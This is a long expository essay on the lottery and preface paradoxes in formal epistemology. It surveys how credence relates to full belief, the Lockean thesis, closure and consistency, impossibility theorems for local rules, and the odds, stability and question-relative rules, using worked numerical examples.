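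Even so, according to Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, most philosophers came to think that the drawbacks of giving up closure are too great. Suppose a detective believes that one of three people stole the painting, that the first did not and that the second did not. She should surely conclude that the third did. But if her credence in each premise is 0.95, her credence in the conclusion may be as low as 0.85. Without closure, she can believe every premise of an argument, see that it is valid and still decline to believe the conclusion. It also becomes unclear what anyone achieves by showing that an opponent's views together lead to an absurd conclusion, since the opponent can keep each view and refuse to combine them.

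Opponents of closure can reply that this is how we ought to treat long arguments. If an argument has 300 uncertain premises, nobody should trust its conclusion merely because each premise looks good. That seems right, but the reply is less comfortable for short arguments. If two independent beliefs each have a credence of exactly 0.95, their conjunction has 0.9025 and already falls below the threshold. A person could then believe that it will rain and believe that the bus will be late, yet not believe that it will rain and the bus will be late, which sounds very odd. (Hannes Leitgeb has a further argument for closure, about people who learn something they already believe.)

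Closure has odd results of its own. If the author believes that her whole book is correct, she should also believe that any reviewer who reports a mistake in it will be wrong. She should believe this before seeing any reviews, even though she remembers that reviewers found mistakes in her last book. No sensible author thinks like this, and I suspect the preface persuades people mainly because they can imagine being her.

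### Living with inconsistency

Even if Maya gives up closure and refuses to conjoin her beliefs about the tickets, those hundred beliefs and her belief that one ticket will win cannot all be true. Anyone who keeps the Lockean thesis must therefore allow some inconsistent sets of beliefs. They need not allow belief in an outright contradiction, because a contradiction has credence 0.

In 1965 Makinson was hesitant about this. He suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but that the set is not, and admitted that the implication was "perhaps unwelcome", since the author would have to change her beliefs to make the set rational. It is hard to see which one she should change if each is rational.

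By 2012 Makinson was more willing to let the author of the preface keep her inconsistent beliefs. She could drop the belief that her book contains mistakes, but her experience gives her good reason to hold it. She could cut claims until no serious risk of error remained, but that would leave very little in the book. Or she could check everything again, which Makinson recommends until the effort stops being worthwhile. In the lottery, the alternative to inconsistency is to suspend judgement on every ticket, and he thinks this has drawbacks too. Someone who does so might fail to warn a friend who is spending his savings on tickets, in the faint hope that one of them will win.

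Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have proposed replacing consistency with a weaker requirement, that no other set of beliefs would be more accurate in every outcome. Maya's friend failed this test with his three beliefs about the umbrella. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson describes the requirement as an extension of Joyce's accuracy argument from credences to full beliefs. He adds in *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)* that it follows from an evidential norm, so people whose beliefs meet that norm also meet the requirement.

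Maya's beliefs pass this test. Suppose that a true belief scores 1 and a false one −19, which gives a threshold of 0.95. Whichever ticket wins, exactly one of her 101 beliefs is false, so she scores 100 − 19 = 81. She could make her beliefs consistent by suspending judgement on one ticket. She would then score 100 if that ticket won and 80 otherwise, for an expected score of 80.2, which is lower than the 81 she gets by being inconsistent.

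In classical logic, however, anything follows from inconsistent premises. If Maya reasoned freely from all her beliefs about the lottery, she could prove any falsehood. She can avoid this risk by never conjoining her beliefs. If she conjoins only a few at a time, the risk is small and she can calculate it.

Some philosophers think it is absurd to hold beliefs that one can see are inconsistent. Littlejohn (2024) argues that holding such beliefs can be rational on at least one important notion of belief, and suggests that the two sides may have different attitudes in mind. Maya's beliefs will seem harmless to someone who takes belief to be a kind of confidence, but much worse to someone who thinks that believing something means treating the question as closed.

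The number of beliefs needed to produce an inconsistency also matters. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens 1999) uses versions of both puzzles to work out how belief relates to confidence. Suppose someone has n beliefs, each with a credence of at least t. Her credence that any particular one is false is at most 1 − t, so her credence that at least one is false is at most n(1 − t). If the beliefs are inconsistent, it is certain that at least one is false, so n(1 − t) must be at least 1, and n must be at least 1/(1 − t).

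At a threshold of 0.8, any four beliefs that fit the Lockean thesis are jointly consistent. At 0.95 any nineteen are, and at 0.99 any ninety-nine. The limit is exact. Suppose we take it as settled that exactly one ticket will win a fair lottery with 20 tickets. Each ticket then has a 0.95 chance of losing, so at a threshold of 0.95 we believe of each ticket that it will lose, and these twenty beliefs are inconsistent with what we take as settled.

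This answers much of the charge that the Lockean thesis permits sloppy thinking. The great cook with the overcooked eggs has three beliefs that no coherent credences can all put above 2/3, so a threshold of 0.8 rules out her holding all three without the help of a separate consistency norm. The thesis still allows inconsistencies spread across large sets of beliefs, which Makinson was willing to tolerate. He remarks that Kyburg's puzzle would be much less convincing with a dozen tickets than with a million.

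The calculation can also be reversed to estimate a person's threshold. If she believes that a given ticket will lose when there are 20 tickets but not when there are 19, her threshold is above 18/19, or about 0.947, and no higher than 0.95. This assumes that she forms beliefs about lotteries the same way she forms other beliefs, which many people don't.

### Treating lottery tickets differently

Dana Nelkin thinks that people are right to treat lottery cases differently from everyday ones. In her chapter of Douven's collection, she says that she rationally believes she will be in Munich next month, although airlines cancel a small percentage of transatlantic flights and a volcanic eruption could ground the others. A given ticket in a million-ticket lottery is far less likely to win than her trip is to fall through, yet she denies that it is rational to believe the ticket will lose. She explains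 that the evidence about the ticket is only statistical, whereas her evidence about Munich also includes her own intentions and a receipt for the flight. More generally, she argues that it is never rational to believe something solely because it has a high statistical probability.

If this view is right, Maya should not believe of any ticket that it will lose, and the five-step argument fails at the first step. Closure and consistency can then both be kept. But no credence, however high, would be sufficient for belief, and nobody could work out Maya's beliefs from her credences without knowing what kind of evidence they were based on.

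A critic might ask why the evidence should matter once it has fixed the credence. Many people grant that they don't *know* their ticket will lose but insist that, given the odds, it is reasonable to believe it will. Nelkin replies that someone with only statistical evidence cannot suppose that her belief has any causal or explanatory connection with the fact that would make it true.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proved, on very weak assumptions about rationality, that no rule for deriving beliefs from credences, however clever, can exclude the lottery beliefs if it makes belief in each proposition depend only on that proposition's own credence.

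The preface is harder for Nelkin. An author's evidence for her claims consists of documents, interviews and experiments, so the thesis gives her no reason to give up any of those claims. It might rule out her belief that the book contains a mistake, if her only evidence for that belief is how often such books contain mistakes. Her beliefs would then be consistent, but closure would still require her to believe the conjunction of her claims, in which her credence is 0.37.

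### Believing the whole book

Perhaps she should believe it. Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, Verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, argues that an inquirer may rationally accept a proposition that is probably false if it is close enough to the truth. The author's conjunction does seem close. With 100 independent claims at 0.99 each, she should expect about one mistake. Her credence that there are no more than three is 0.98, and a book with three mistakes can still be a very good account of its subject.

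The proposal explains why a careful author can stand behind her book, but it is less clear that she believes the conjunction of its claims outright. A person can think a map is accurate enough to drive by without believing that every road on it is in the right place. In the lottery, the claim that all hundred tickets will lose is wrong about only one, so by the same measure it is at least as close to the truth as the book. Unless something else distinguishes the two cases, Maya could accept that claim even though she knows it is false.

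Martin Smith also lets the preface author believe the conjunction of the book's claims, but he treats the lottery differently. On his view, whether a belief is justified depends on whether an error would need special explanation, not on how probable the error is. A mistake in a well-researched claim would need such an explanation, but a winning ticket would not.

Anyone who allows the author to believe her whole book has to explain the preface, where she appears to deny it. Kim, in *This paper surely contains some errors*, notes that authors typically write that a book "surely" or "undoubtedly" contains errors, or is "bound to". He argues that when an author reasonably writes such a sentence, it does not follow that she rationally believes the book contains errors. He may well be right about the English words, and his point weakens Makinson's original version of the paradox. But it does not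 help the Lockean thesis, which applies to her credences whatever she writes. If her book has 299 independent claims and her credence in each is 0.99, a threshold of 0.95 requires her to believe that at least one of them is false.

Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, also want her to be able to believe the conjunction, but they keep both halves of the Lockean thesis. Their solution is to ask for more confidence in each claim. Let r be the threshold and n the number of claims. If her credence in each claim is at least s, the improbability of the conjunction is at most n(1 − s). To keep this no higher than 1 − r, it is enough that

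s = (n + r − 1) / n.

The table gives some of the values that they calculate.

| Number of claims | Credence needed in each, threshold 0.8 | Credence needed in each, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 | 0.99995 |

An author who meets this standard can believe every claim and their conjunction without breaking any of the norms. The formula holds however the claims are related, but assuming that they are independent barely lowers the credence she needs. With 100 independent claims and a threshold of 0.95, she would still need a credence of about 0.9995 in each.

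Bonzio and colleagues use the term "quasi-dogmatism" for the consequence that people should believe only what they are nearly certain of. Few historians are 99.95 per cent sure of every sentence they publish. The standard also rises with the length of the book, so adding one more well-supported claim can mean that some of the earlier claims no longer meet it.

In the lottery case, if Maya considers all 100 tickets, the formula requires a credence of 0.9995 in each belief. She has only 0.99, so she should not believe of any ticket that it will lose. If she considers only tickets 1 to 5, the requirement falls to 0.99, and she may believe that all five will lose. So whether she may believe that ticket 1 will lose depends on how many other tickets she is considering.

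### Certainty, or a change of subject

Neither puzzle arises if the threshold is 1, because the conjunction of any finite number of propositions with probability 1 also has probability 1. Isaac Levi defended a view of this kind, though as early as 1963 Kyburg objected that such a standard is too sceptical. Closure can also still fail for infinite sets of propositions. On the usual mathematical model of a dart thrown at a board, the probability that the dart will miss any particular point is 1, yet it is bound to hit some point.

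A less drastic option is to let belief depend on context. If somebody asks Maya whether ticket 1 will win, there are two possible answers, and she believes that it will lose because her credence in that answer is 0.99. If the question is instead which ticket will win, there are a hundred equally likely answers, and she believes only that one of the tickets will win. Her beliefs can be consistent and closed within each context, because she never believes all at once, of each of the hundred tickets, that it will lose.

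In *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, Hong defends a similar view about knowledge, which he calls Socraticism. On this view, we do not know much in any given context, but he argues that most of what we say about who knows what can still be true. An author might count as knowing each of her claims when someone asks about it, yet never count as knowing all of them together.

Under Leitgeb's stability rule, belief requires a probability that stays high under every supposition compatible with one's beliefs. This rule also makes belief depend on context, which Douven considers a drawback. In the lottery, Maya stops believing that ticket 1 will lose because the question now includes the other ninety-nine tickets, even though her evidence and her credence of 0.99 that it will lose have not changed.

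## Why no rule that looks at one proposition at a time can work

The lottery defeats every rule that sets a single threshold below 1. Someone could instead set a high threshold for lottery tickets and a lower one for umbrellas, or believe certain propositions only when her credence in them falls within some range, such as 0.7 to 0.8. All these rules are local, which means that whether a person believes a proposition depends only on her credence in that proposition. Under a holistic rule, it can also depend on her credences in other propositions. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List 2018) proves that every local rule has the same problem as the single threshold.

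### Four requirements

Dietrich and List start with four things one might want from a rule that turns credences into beliefs:

- Universal domain: the rule works for all credences that obey the probability axioms.
- Consistency and completeness: the resulting beliefs could all be true together, and they include either each proposition under consideration or its negation.
- Propositionwise independence: if a person has the same credence in a proposition in two situations, she believes it in both or in neither. This is the requirement that the rule be local.
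- Certainty preservation: if all her credences are 0 or 1, she believes exactly the propositions in which her credence is 1.

A rule can meet all four requirements in very simple cases. If the only question is whether it will rain, Maya can believe that it will when her credence is above 0.5 and otherwise believe that it won't. But once there are three or more possibilities, and she has credences in all the propositions one can build from them, no rule meets all four.

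Completeness is an odd requirement because it forbids suspending judgement. Maya would need a belief about how a fair coin had landed. Dietrich and List agree that completeness is implausible as a general norm and use it only as a starting point. Their second theorem replaces it with closure, which allows her to suspend judgement. The only rule that then meets the requirements is to believe a proposition if and only if one's credence in it is 1.

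### How a local rule breaks down

The example of Maya's umbrella shows why no local rule can work. Suppose such a rule has Maya believe that her umbrella is not at the café whenever her credence in that is 0.9. Under universal domain, we can vary her other credences freely.

1. Let her credences be 0.1 for the café, 0.9 for the bus and 0 for the office. She believes that the umbrella is not at the café, and she is certain that it is not at the office. By closure she believes that it is on the bus, in which her credence is 0.9. Since the rule is local, she must believe this whenever her credence in it is 0.9.
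2. Now let them be 0 for the café, 0.9 for the bus and 0.1 for the office. She believes that the umbrella is on the bus, so by closure she believes that it is not at the office. Her credence in that is 0.9 too. By swapping the places around, we can show in the same way that 0.9 is enough for any proposition about where the umbrella is.
3. Next, let them be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. She believes that the umbrella is not at the café and that it is not on the bus, because her credence in each is 0.9. By closure she believes that it is at the office, so 0.8 is enough for belief as well.
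4. The same reasoning takes us from 0.8 to 0.6, and from 0.6 to 0.2.
5. Finally, let them be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Maya now believes that the umbrella is at the café and also that it is on the bus, which is inconsistent.

(Step 1 assumes that she believes whatever she is certain of. Certainty preservation guarantees this when all her credences are 0 or 1, and locality extends it to every other case.)

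Each round doubles the distance from certainty, so any starting point below 1 eventually leads to an inconsistency, after three rounds from 0.9 and six from 0.99. Raising the threshold therefore doesn't help, even with only three possibilities, whereas the lottery needs more tickets as the threshold rises. Separate thresholds for different propositions don't help either, because the first two steps show that a credence high enough for belief in one proposition is high enough for belief in all the others.

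### Possible worlds as voters

Dietrich and List instead reached their theorems through the theory of how groups combine their members' judgements. Suppose three friends disagree about where the umbrella is. One is sure it is at the café, another that it is on the bus, and the third that it is at the office. If they vote on each place separately, a two-thirds majority says it is not at the café, and likewise for the bus and the office. As a group they reject all three places, although each of them thinks it is in one of the three.

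If we replace each friend with a possibility that has a probability of 1/3, Maya's credence is 2/3 that the umbrella is not at the café, 2/3 that it is not on the bus, and 2/3 that it is not at the office. In general, we can treat each possible world as a voter whose vote is weighted by that world's probability. Maya's credence in a proposition is then the share of the vote for it.

The proof starts by supposing that some rule meets all four of the original requirements. Any group could then use that rule as a voting method by treating the share of its members who accept each proposition as a credence and applying the rule to those credences. As long as each member's judgements are consistent and complete, the shares obey the probability axioms. The group's judgements would also be consistent and complete, its verdict on each proposition would depend only on the votes on that proposition,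 and it would adopt any set of judgements that all its members shared.

But a theorem about voting implies that any method with these features is a dictatorship, in which the same member's judgements always become the group's. This method cannot be a dictatorship, because it depends only on the shares and not on who voted which way, so no such rule exists.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections follows from the same result. Arrow showed that, given some plausible conditions, only a dictatorship can combine people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking. A ranking is a set of judgements of the form "x is preferable to y", so combining rankings is a special case of combining judgements. Dietrich and List therefore call their theorem a sibling of Arrow's.

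If the theorem about voting requires closure instead of completeness, it also allows oligarchies, in which the group accepts whatever all the members of some fixed subgroup accept. The only oligarchy that treats everyone alike is the one that includes everyone, so the group accepts a proposition only if every member accepts it. For a single person's beliefs, unanimity corresponds to a credence of 1.

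Douven and Romeijn had already connected the lottery with group judgement in 2007, but they used results about belief to learn about voting. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) combines the two problems and examines when a group can turn its members' credences into collective beliefs.

### Which requirement to give up

No rule meets all the requirements, so anyone who wants a rule must drop or weaken at least one of them. Dropping completeness alone leaves only the certainty rule, which most philosophers find too sceptical. Dropping certainty preservation while keeping the other requirements, including completeness, is worse, because if the number of possibilities is finite, the only rules left give a person the same beliefs whatever her credences are.

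Giving up universal domain is a little more tempting, but it is harder to defend for one person's credences than in the theory of voting. A person could keep an ordinary threshold and apply it only where it produces consistent and closed beliefs. In voting, a restriction like this can be reasonable because members who talk before they vote may come to disagree less. But a person should be equally confident of each ticket winning a fair lottery, and it would be strange to forbid those credences because they cause trouble for a theory of belief.

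Kyburg's remedy was to give up closure. A threshold can then still guarantee consistency if it is high enough for the propositions under consideration. Call a set of propositions minimally inconsistent if they cannot all be true but removing any one would make the rest consistent. Dietrich and List show that if the largest such set has k members, believing only propositions with credence above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency.

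Someone who keeps the same high threshold for every question must tolerate some inconsistencies, but only among large sets of beliefs, and Dietrich and List regard these as less blatant than inconsistencies among small sets.

Dietrich and List think propositionwise independence is the best requirement to drop. Propositions bear on one another, so a belief in one can reasonably depend on credences in others. We also have less reason to insist on independence for beliefs than for votes. If a group's verdict on one proposition depends on the votes on another, members can get their way on the first by misreporting their views on the second, but Maya has no comparable reason to misreport her credences to herself.

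Some holistic rules are not very attractive, however. Under one kind, a person considers propositions in a fixed order. She believes a proposition if it follows from the beliefs she has already formed, or if her credence in it meets a threshold and it is consistent with those beliefs. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and Maya's credence in each place is 1/3. If she first considers whether the umbrella is not at the café and then whether it is not on the bus, she believes both and concludes that it is at the office. If she starts with the bus and the office, she concludes that it is at the café. Her beliefs are consistent and closed, but she ends up believing something in which her credence is only 1/3, and the place she settles on depends on the order.

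Jake Chandler has defended another kind of rule, which selects the set of beliefs closest to the person's credences on some measure of distance. Leitgeb's stability rule is also holistic, because its threshold depends on the person's credences as a whole.

### Letting credences leave some choice

Each rule so far assigns exactly one set of beliefs to any given credences. If James was right about truth and error, this is too strict, because two people with the same credences can reasonably differ in what they believe. Perhaps the trouble comes from requiring a rule to give a single answer.

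Dietrich and List (2021), in *The Relation between Degrees of Belief and Binary Beliefs*, show that it does not. Instead of a rule, they consider any way of sorting combinations of credences and beliefs into those that are rationally permissible and those that are not. A person's credences require her to believe a proposition if every permissible set of beliefs includes it. The conditions are now as follows:

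- Every credence function that obeys the probability axioms is permissible.
- Only consistent and closed sets of beliefs are permissible.
- A credence of 1 in a proposition requires belief in it.
- At least sometimes, a credence below 1 requires belief.
- Whether belief in a proposition is required depends only on the credence in that proposition.

These five conditions are also incompatible. Maya's credences require her to believe the propositions that belong to every permissible set of beliefs. Each permissible set is consistent and closed, so the set of propositions they share is too. Her credences determine this shared set, and by the last condition they do so locally. By the earlier theorem, it contains only her certainties, but the fourth condition requires more. Dietrich and List conclude that locality is the source of the impossibility.

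One of their holistic alternatives applies a threshold to a person's beliefs taken together. With a threshold of 0.95, Maya may hold any closed set of beliefs whose conjunction has a credence above 0.95, as long as adding any further belief would bring that credence down to 0.95 or below. In the lottery with a hundred tickets, she may pick any four and believe that they will lose, because her credence in that conjunction is 0.96. She need not believe that any particular ticket will lose, since she could pick four others. Suppose that she is also 0.99 confident that her train will be on time, and is considering only whether it will be. She must then believe that it will, although she is just as confident that any given ticket will lose.

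This verdict seems sensible for the train, but it is hard to see why someone would believe that tickets 1 to 4 will lose but not believe the same of tickets 5 to 8. The proposal also means that we can't work out Maya's beliefs from her credences alone, because she would have to tell us which four tickets she picked.

### Making an exception for lotteries

A more obvious repair is to let high probability justify belief except in cases like the lottery. John Pollock, for instance, proposed that a proposition whose probability is above the threshold is acceptable unless it belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of propositions whose probabilities are all above the threshold. This excludes the lottery beliefs and seems to allow ordinary ones.

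*Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Williamson 2006) shows that the paradox can also arise for ordinary beliefs. Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.95 and Maya's credence that she owns an umbrella is 0.999. For each ticket in the hundred-ticket lottery, consider the proposition that either Maya does not own an umbrella or this ticket will lose. Her credence in each of these propositions is at least 0.99, so the threshold rule has her believe them all, along with the proposition that she owns an umbrella. Together, these beliefs entail that every ticket will lose, which she knows to be false.

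So the proposition that she has an umbrella belongs to an inconsistent set of highly probable propositions. The hundred propositions about tickets are consistent by themselves, since they would all be true if she had no umbrella. Any minimally inconsistent part of the set must therefore include the proposition that she has an umbrella, so Pollock's exception rules out believing it. The argument works for any proposition in which her credence is above the threshold and below 1. Sharon Ryan and Douven himself had suggested similar exceptions, which fail in the same way.

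Douven and Williamson then generalized the argument to every exception that one can state purely in terms of logic and probability. Suppose there are ten equally probable possibilities, and a proposition true in exactly nine of them meets some formal condition sufficient for acceptance. There are ten propositions of this kind, each false in a different possibility. Swapping two possibilities changes nothing in the logic or the probabilities, so the other nine propositions meet the condition too. By closure, the person should accept the conjunction of all ten, which is a contradiction. The same method works for any finite number of equally probable possibilities and any proposition with a probability below 1.

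It doesn't help much to allow people to conjoin their beliefs only when the result is consistent. In a million-ticket lottery, someone could then conjoin her beliefs that tickets 2 to 1,000,000 will lose and conclude that ticket 1 will win.

Unlike Dietrich and List's theorems, this result also applies to holistic rules, because the condition may refer to all of a person's credences. But it assumes that the possibilities are equally probable. Maya's original credences were 0.90 for the café, 0.06 for the bus and 0.04 for the office. No two of these are equal, so we cannot swap two places without changing the probabilities, and the argument does not apply. A rule can therefore allow her to believe the umbrella is at the café, provided it allows no uncertain beliefs in a fair lottery.

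Chandler's reply, *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?* (2010), denies that the general theorem has the force that Douven and Williamson claim for it. In his view, they have found a precise description of the propositions that nobody should accept, namely lottery propositions where all the tickets have equal chances. He uses that description to construct a new exception that avoids the paradox.

Unequal credences may not avoid the theorem in the end, because one can always divide the possibilities more finely. Maya could use an irrelevant chance event to divide hers into fifty equally probable ones, with the umbrella at the café in 45, on the bus in three and at the office in two. The theorem then applies, so no formal rule that respects closure and consistency can let her believe that the umbrella is at the café. Smith uses finer divisions of this kind in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for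 Infinite Probability Spaces* to extend the result to infinitely many possibilities. He assumes that a proposition that meets the condition for acceptance on a fine division also meets it on a coarser one, an assumption that holds for all the exceptions Douven and Williamson discussed.

A defender of formal rules can accept all this and say that Maya should believe the umbrella is at the café when she is considering only the three places, but not when she is considering the fifty possibilities. What she should believe would then depend on how finely she divides the possibilities, as it does under Leitgeb's rule. The theorem does not settle whether that is tolerable. It also does not apply to exceptions that refer to something other than logic and probability, such as Nelkin's exception for purely statistical evidence.

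The theorems also leave open whether beliefs can be derived from credences at all. A holistic rule may still determine all of Maya's beliefs from all of her credences and the possibilities she is considering. But if we want closure, consistency and some beliefs that fall short of certainty, we can't work out whether she should believe a proposition from her credence in it alone. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, defend a family of rules that keep beliefs closed, avoid the lottery paradox and still let people believe propositions they are not certain of.

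## Rules that keep beliefs consistent and closed

A person can form beliefs by choosing which possibilities to rule out, instead of checking whether each proposition is probable enough. She then believes whatever is true in every remaining possibility, so her beliefs are closed, and they are consistent as long as at least one possibility remains.

The hard part is deciding which possibilities to rule out. No local rule can do this while keeping Maya's beliefs consistent and closed, so she has to compare possibilities with one another. The main proposals differ over which comparisons she should make.

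### The odds rule

Lin and Kelly compare each possibility with the most probable one. Douven and Rott rewrite the rule so that its parameter t runs on the same scale as the Lockean threshold. In this form, one rules out a possibility w when

Pr(w) / Pr(w*) ≤ (1 − t) / t,

where w* is the most probable possibility. At t = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.25, so Maya rules out anything no more than a quarter as probable as the front-runner. (Versions of the rule differ over exact ties, but none of the cases below has one.)

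Before the café owner rang, Maya's credences were 0.90 for the café, 0.06 for the bus and 0.04 for the office. The bus and the office are both below 0.225, a quarter of 0.90, so she rules them out and believes that the umbrella is at the café. After the call, her credences are 0.6 for the bus and 0.4 for the office. The office is two thirds as probable as the bus, well above a quarter, so she keeps both possibilities and suspends judgement.

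### The stability rule

In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) starts from the idea that a belief should survive any discovery that does not contradict it. A proposition S is stable if Pr(S | E) > t for every E that is compatible with S and has nonzero probability. Under the stability rule, a person believes the strongest stable proposition and everything it entails.

Checking every possible discovery would be hopeless, but only the most damaging one matters. Let m be the probability of the least probable possibility in S. The worst thing Maya could learn, short of learning that S is false, is that either S is false or this least probable possibility is the actual one. Her credence in S would then be

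m / (m + Pr(not S)),

which is above t exactly when

Pr(not S) < m(1 − t) / t.

To apply the rule, she lists the possibilities from most to least probable and tests the first one alone. If it fails, she adds the next and tests again, stopping at the first set that passes. If no smaller set passes, she ends up with the whole list, which always passes but leaves her believing only what she is certain of. Before the call, the café passes alone because 0.10 is less than a quarter of 0.90.

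Leitgeb's later theory is more permissive because it requires a person's strongest belief to be stable but not to be the strongest stable proposition available (Mierzewski 2025, *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*). Staffel (2016), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, gives an example with six possibilities whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. At t = 0.5 the first two together are stable, since the other four total 0.2, which is less than 0.3. The first three are also stable, as are the first four, the first five and all six. A person with these credences could have any of these five sets as her strongest belief, and Leitgeb leaves the choice to her context, including the stakes and what she is attending to. Anyone who wants to derive beliefs from credences therefore needs the earlier rule. That rule is also demanding, since only the full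 list of six is stable if t is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Either version lets Leitgeb keep both the Lockean thesis and closure. Suppose Maya's strongest belief S is stable. Any proposition that leaves out a possibility in S loses at least m in probability, which is more than it could gain from possibilities outside S, so her credence in it is lower than her credence in S. If we set the threshold for belief at Pr(S), she believes exactly the propositions that reach it. The drawback is that the threshold changes whenever her credences do.

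### The question-relative rule

*Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2023) proposes a rule for ruling out answers to a question, such as where the umbrella is. Maya ranks the answers by probability and rules one out if the probabilities of all the more probable answers add up to at least t. With t = 0.8, the café alone reaches the threshold before the call, so she rules out the other answers. After the call, the bus has a probability of only 0.6, so she has to keep the office as a possibility.

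Bayesian statisticians do much the same when they report a credible interval, a range containing the most probable values of an unknown quantity, with a total probability of, say, 95 per cent. Because Maya keeps adding until the total reaches t, her credence in anything she believes is at least t. The rule therefore keeps the Lockean thesis's claim that high credence is necessary for belief, but gives up its claim that high credence is sufficient.

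### Four rules on the same credences

Suppose Maya's credences for the café, the bus and the office are as in the first three rows of the table, and t is 0.8 throughout. The second and third rows are Douven and Rott's examples. The entries give her strongest beliefs short of certainty.

| Credences | Lockean | Odds | Stability | Question-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | Not at the office | Not at the office | Not at the office | Not at the office |
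| 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | Not at the office | Not at the office | None | Not at the office |
| 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 | Not at the office | None | None | Not at the office |
| Fair lottery, 100 tickets | Of each ticket, that it will lose | None | None | None |

In the first three rows, the rules differ only on whether Maya rules out the office. Under the Lockean and question-relative rules, she rules it out in all three because its probability is always below 0.2. Under the odds rule, she rules it out only if its probability is at most a quarter of the café's. The ratios are 1/14, 1/5 and 1/3, so she keeps the office in the third row. Under the stability rule, she compares the office with the bus instead. The ratios are then 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2, and only the first is low enough to rule the office out.

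Every ticket in the lottery is equally likely to win, so under the three new rules she has no reason to rule out one before another, and she keeps them all as possible winners. Under the Lockean rule, she believes of each ticket that it will lose. For any twenty tickets, she even believes that all twenty will lose, since her credence in that is 0.80.

Stability is the most cautious of the four. If S is stable, everything outside S is so improbable that Maya would also rule it out under the odds rule and the question-relative rule, and her credence in S is above t, so the Lockean rule agrees as well. The odds rule and the question-relative rule can each go further than the other. Suppose her credences are 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. The bus and the office are each less than a quarter as probable as the café, so under the odds rule she believes that the umbrella is at the café. Under the question-relative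 rule she rules out nothing, because the café has not reached 0.8 and the other two are tied. (Under the Lockean rule she believes that it isn't on the bus and that it isn't at the office, with a credence of 0.84 in each, but not that it is at the café.)

A credence of 0.68 might be enough for belief, but the odds rule can produce beliefs at much lower credences. In an example from Goodman and Salow, someone holds a deck of cards that is 90 per cent likely to be fair and 10 per cent likely to be a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. She asks whether the deck is fair and which card she will draw. That gives 53 possibilities, of which the trick deck is the most probable at 0.10. Each of the other 52, in which the deck is fair and she draws a particular card, has a probability of about 0.017, roughly a sixth as much. At t = 0.8 she rules out all 52 and believes that she is holding the trick deck,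 although she is 90 per cent confident that she isn't. Raising t to 0.9 prevents this with a 52-card deck, but not with a deck of a hundred different cards.

One could apply the odds rule but believe only what is certain whenever the remaining possibilities have a combined probability below t. Douven and Rott tried this in simulations, at Gerhard Schurz's suggestion, and found it much too sceptical. At low values of t, the odds rule removes so many possibilities that the combined probability of the rest seldom reaches t.

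The question-relative rule avoids these improbable beliefs, but oddly, it can let Maya believe one claim without believing another that she is more confident of. Suppose a question has six answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. The first four total 0.82, so at t = 0.8 Maya believes that the right answer is among them. She does not believe that the fourth answer is wrong, even though her credence that it is wrong is higher, at 0.88. This cannot happen under the stability rule, because anything at least as probable as one of her beliefs is also a belief. Douven and Rott point out that philosophers who treat lotteries as a special case, as Nelkin does, will not want this feature, since they reject the belief that a ticket will lose, however probable that is.

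### The preface under each rule

The preface case shows the differences between the rules more clearly than Maya's umbrella case does. The author has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims. If each possibility specifies which claims are true and which are false, the most probable one is that all are true, with a probability of about 0.37. Any particular possibility with exactly one false claim is 99 times less probable.

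Under the odds rule at t = 0.8, she therefore rules out every mistake and believes that the whole book is correct, even though her credence in that is only 0.37. Douven and Rott concede that the odds rule does not solve the preface paradox on its own, but they note that Lin and Kelly could adopt one of the many existing solutions.

Under the question-relative rule, she starts with the possibility that the book has no mistakes and adds the ways of making one, which brings the total probability to 0.74. That is still too low, so she adds the ways of making two, which brings it to 0.92. She therefore believes that the book contains at most two mistakes. This is a sensible view of a good book, but surprisingly, she ends up believing none of her hundred claims, because for each one she has kept some possibility in which it is false.

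The stability rule lets her believe almost nothing about the book. A set of possibilities passes only if everything outside it is, in total, less than a quarter as probable as its least probable member. The smallest set that passes leaves out only the possibility that all hundred claims are false, so her strongest belief about the book is that at least one of its claims is true. Any smaller set fails because the possibilities with more mistakes are so numerous that their total probability is too high.

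Leitgeb would divide the possibilities more coarsely. If the author asks only whether the book has more than three mistakes, her credence that it has at most three is 0.98, and she believes this under all three rules. If she asks only whether her first claim is true, she also believes that it is under all three.

### When the Lockean rule is already closed

Even under the Lockean rule, beliefs were closed in the first three rows of the table. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) work out when this happens in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, assuming that every possibility has a probability above 0. A probability function has a *step* at a possibility if there are less probable ones and it is more probable than all of them put together. They prove that some threshold between one half and 1 gives closed beliefs that go beyond certainties if and only if there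 is a step somewhere. In Maya's three cases there is a step at the bus, because it is more probable than the office.

The threshold also has to suit the step. In one of their examples, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, with steps at 0.6 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.8, a person believes that one of the first two possibilities is actual, and whatever follows from that. Raising the threshold to 0.95 breaks closure, because she then believes that the third possibility is not actual and that the fourth is not actual, but her credence that neither is actual is only 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 also breaks closure.

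Closure holds at a given threshold if one of a person's beliefs, S, has the lowest credence among them and each possibility in S is more probable than all the possibilities outside S combined. The stability rule is stricter. At a threshold of 0.8, it requires the possibilities outside S to have a combined probability of less than a quarter that of the least probable possibility in S.

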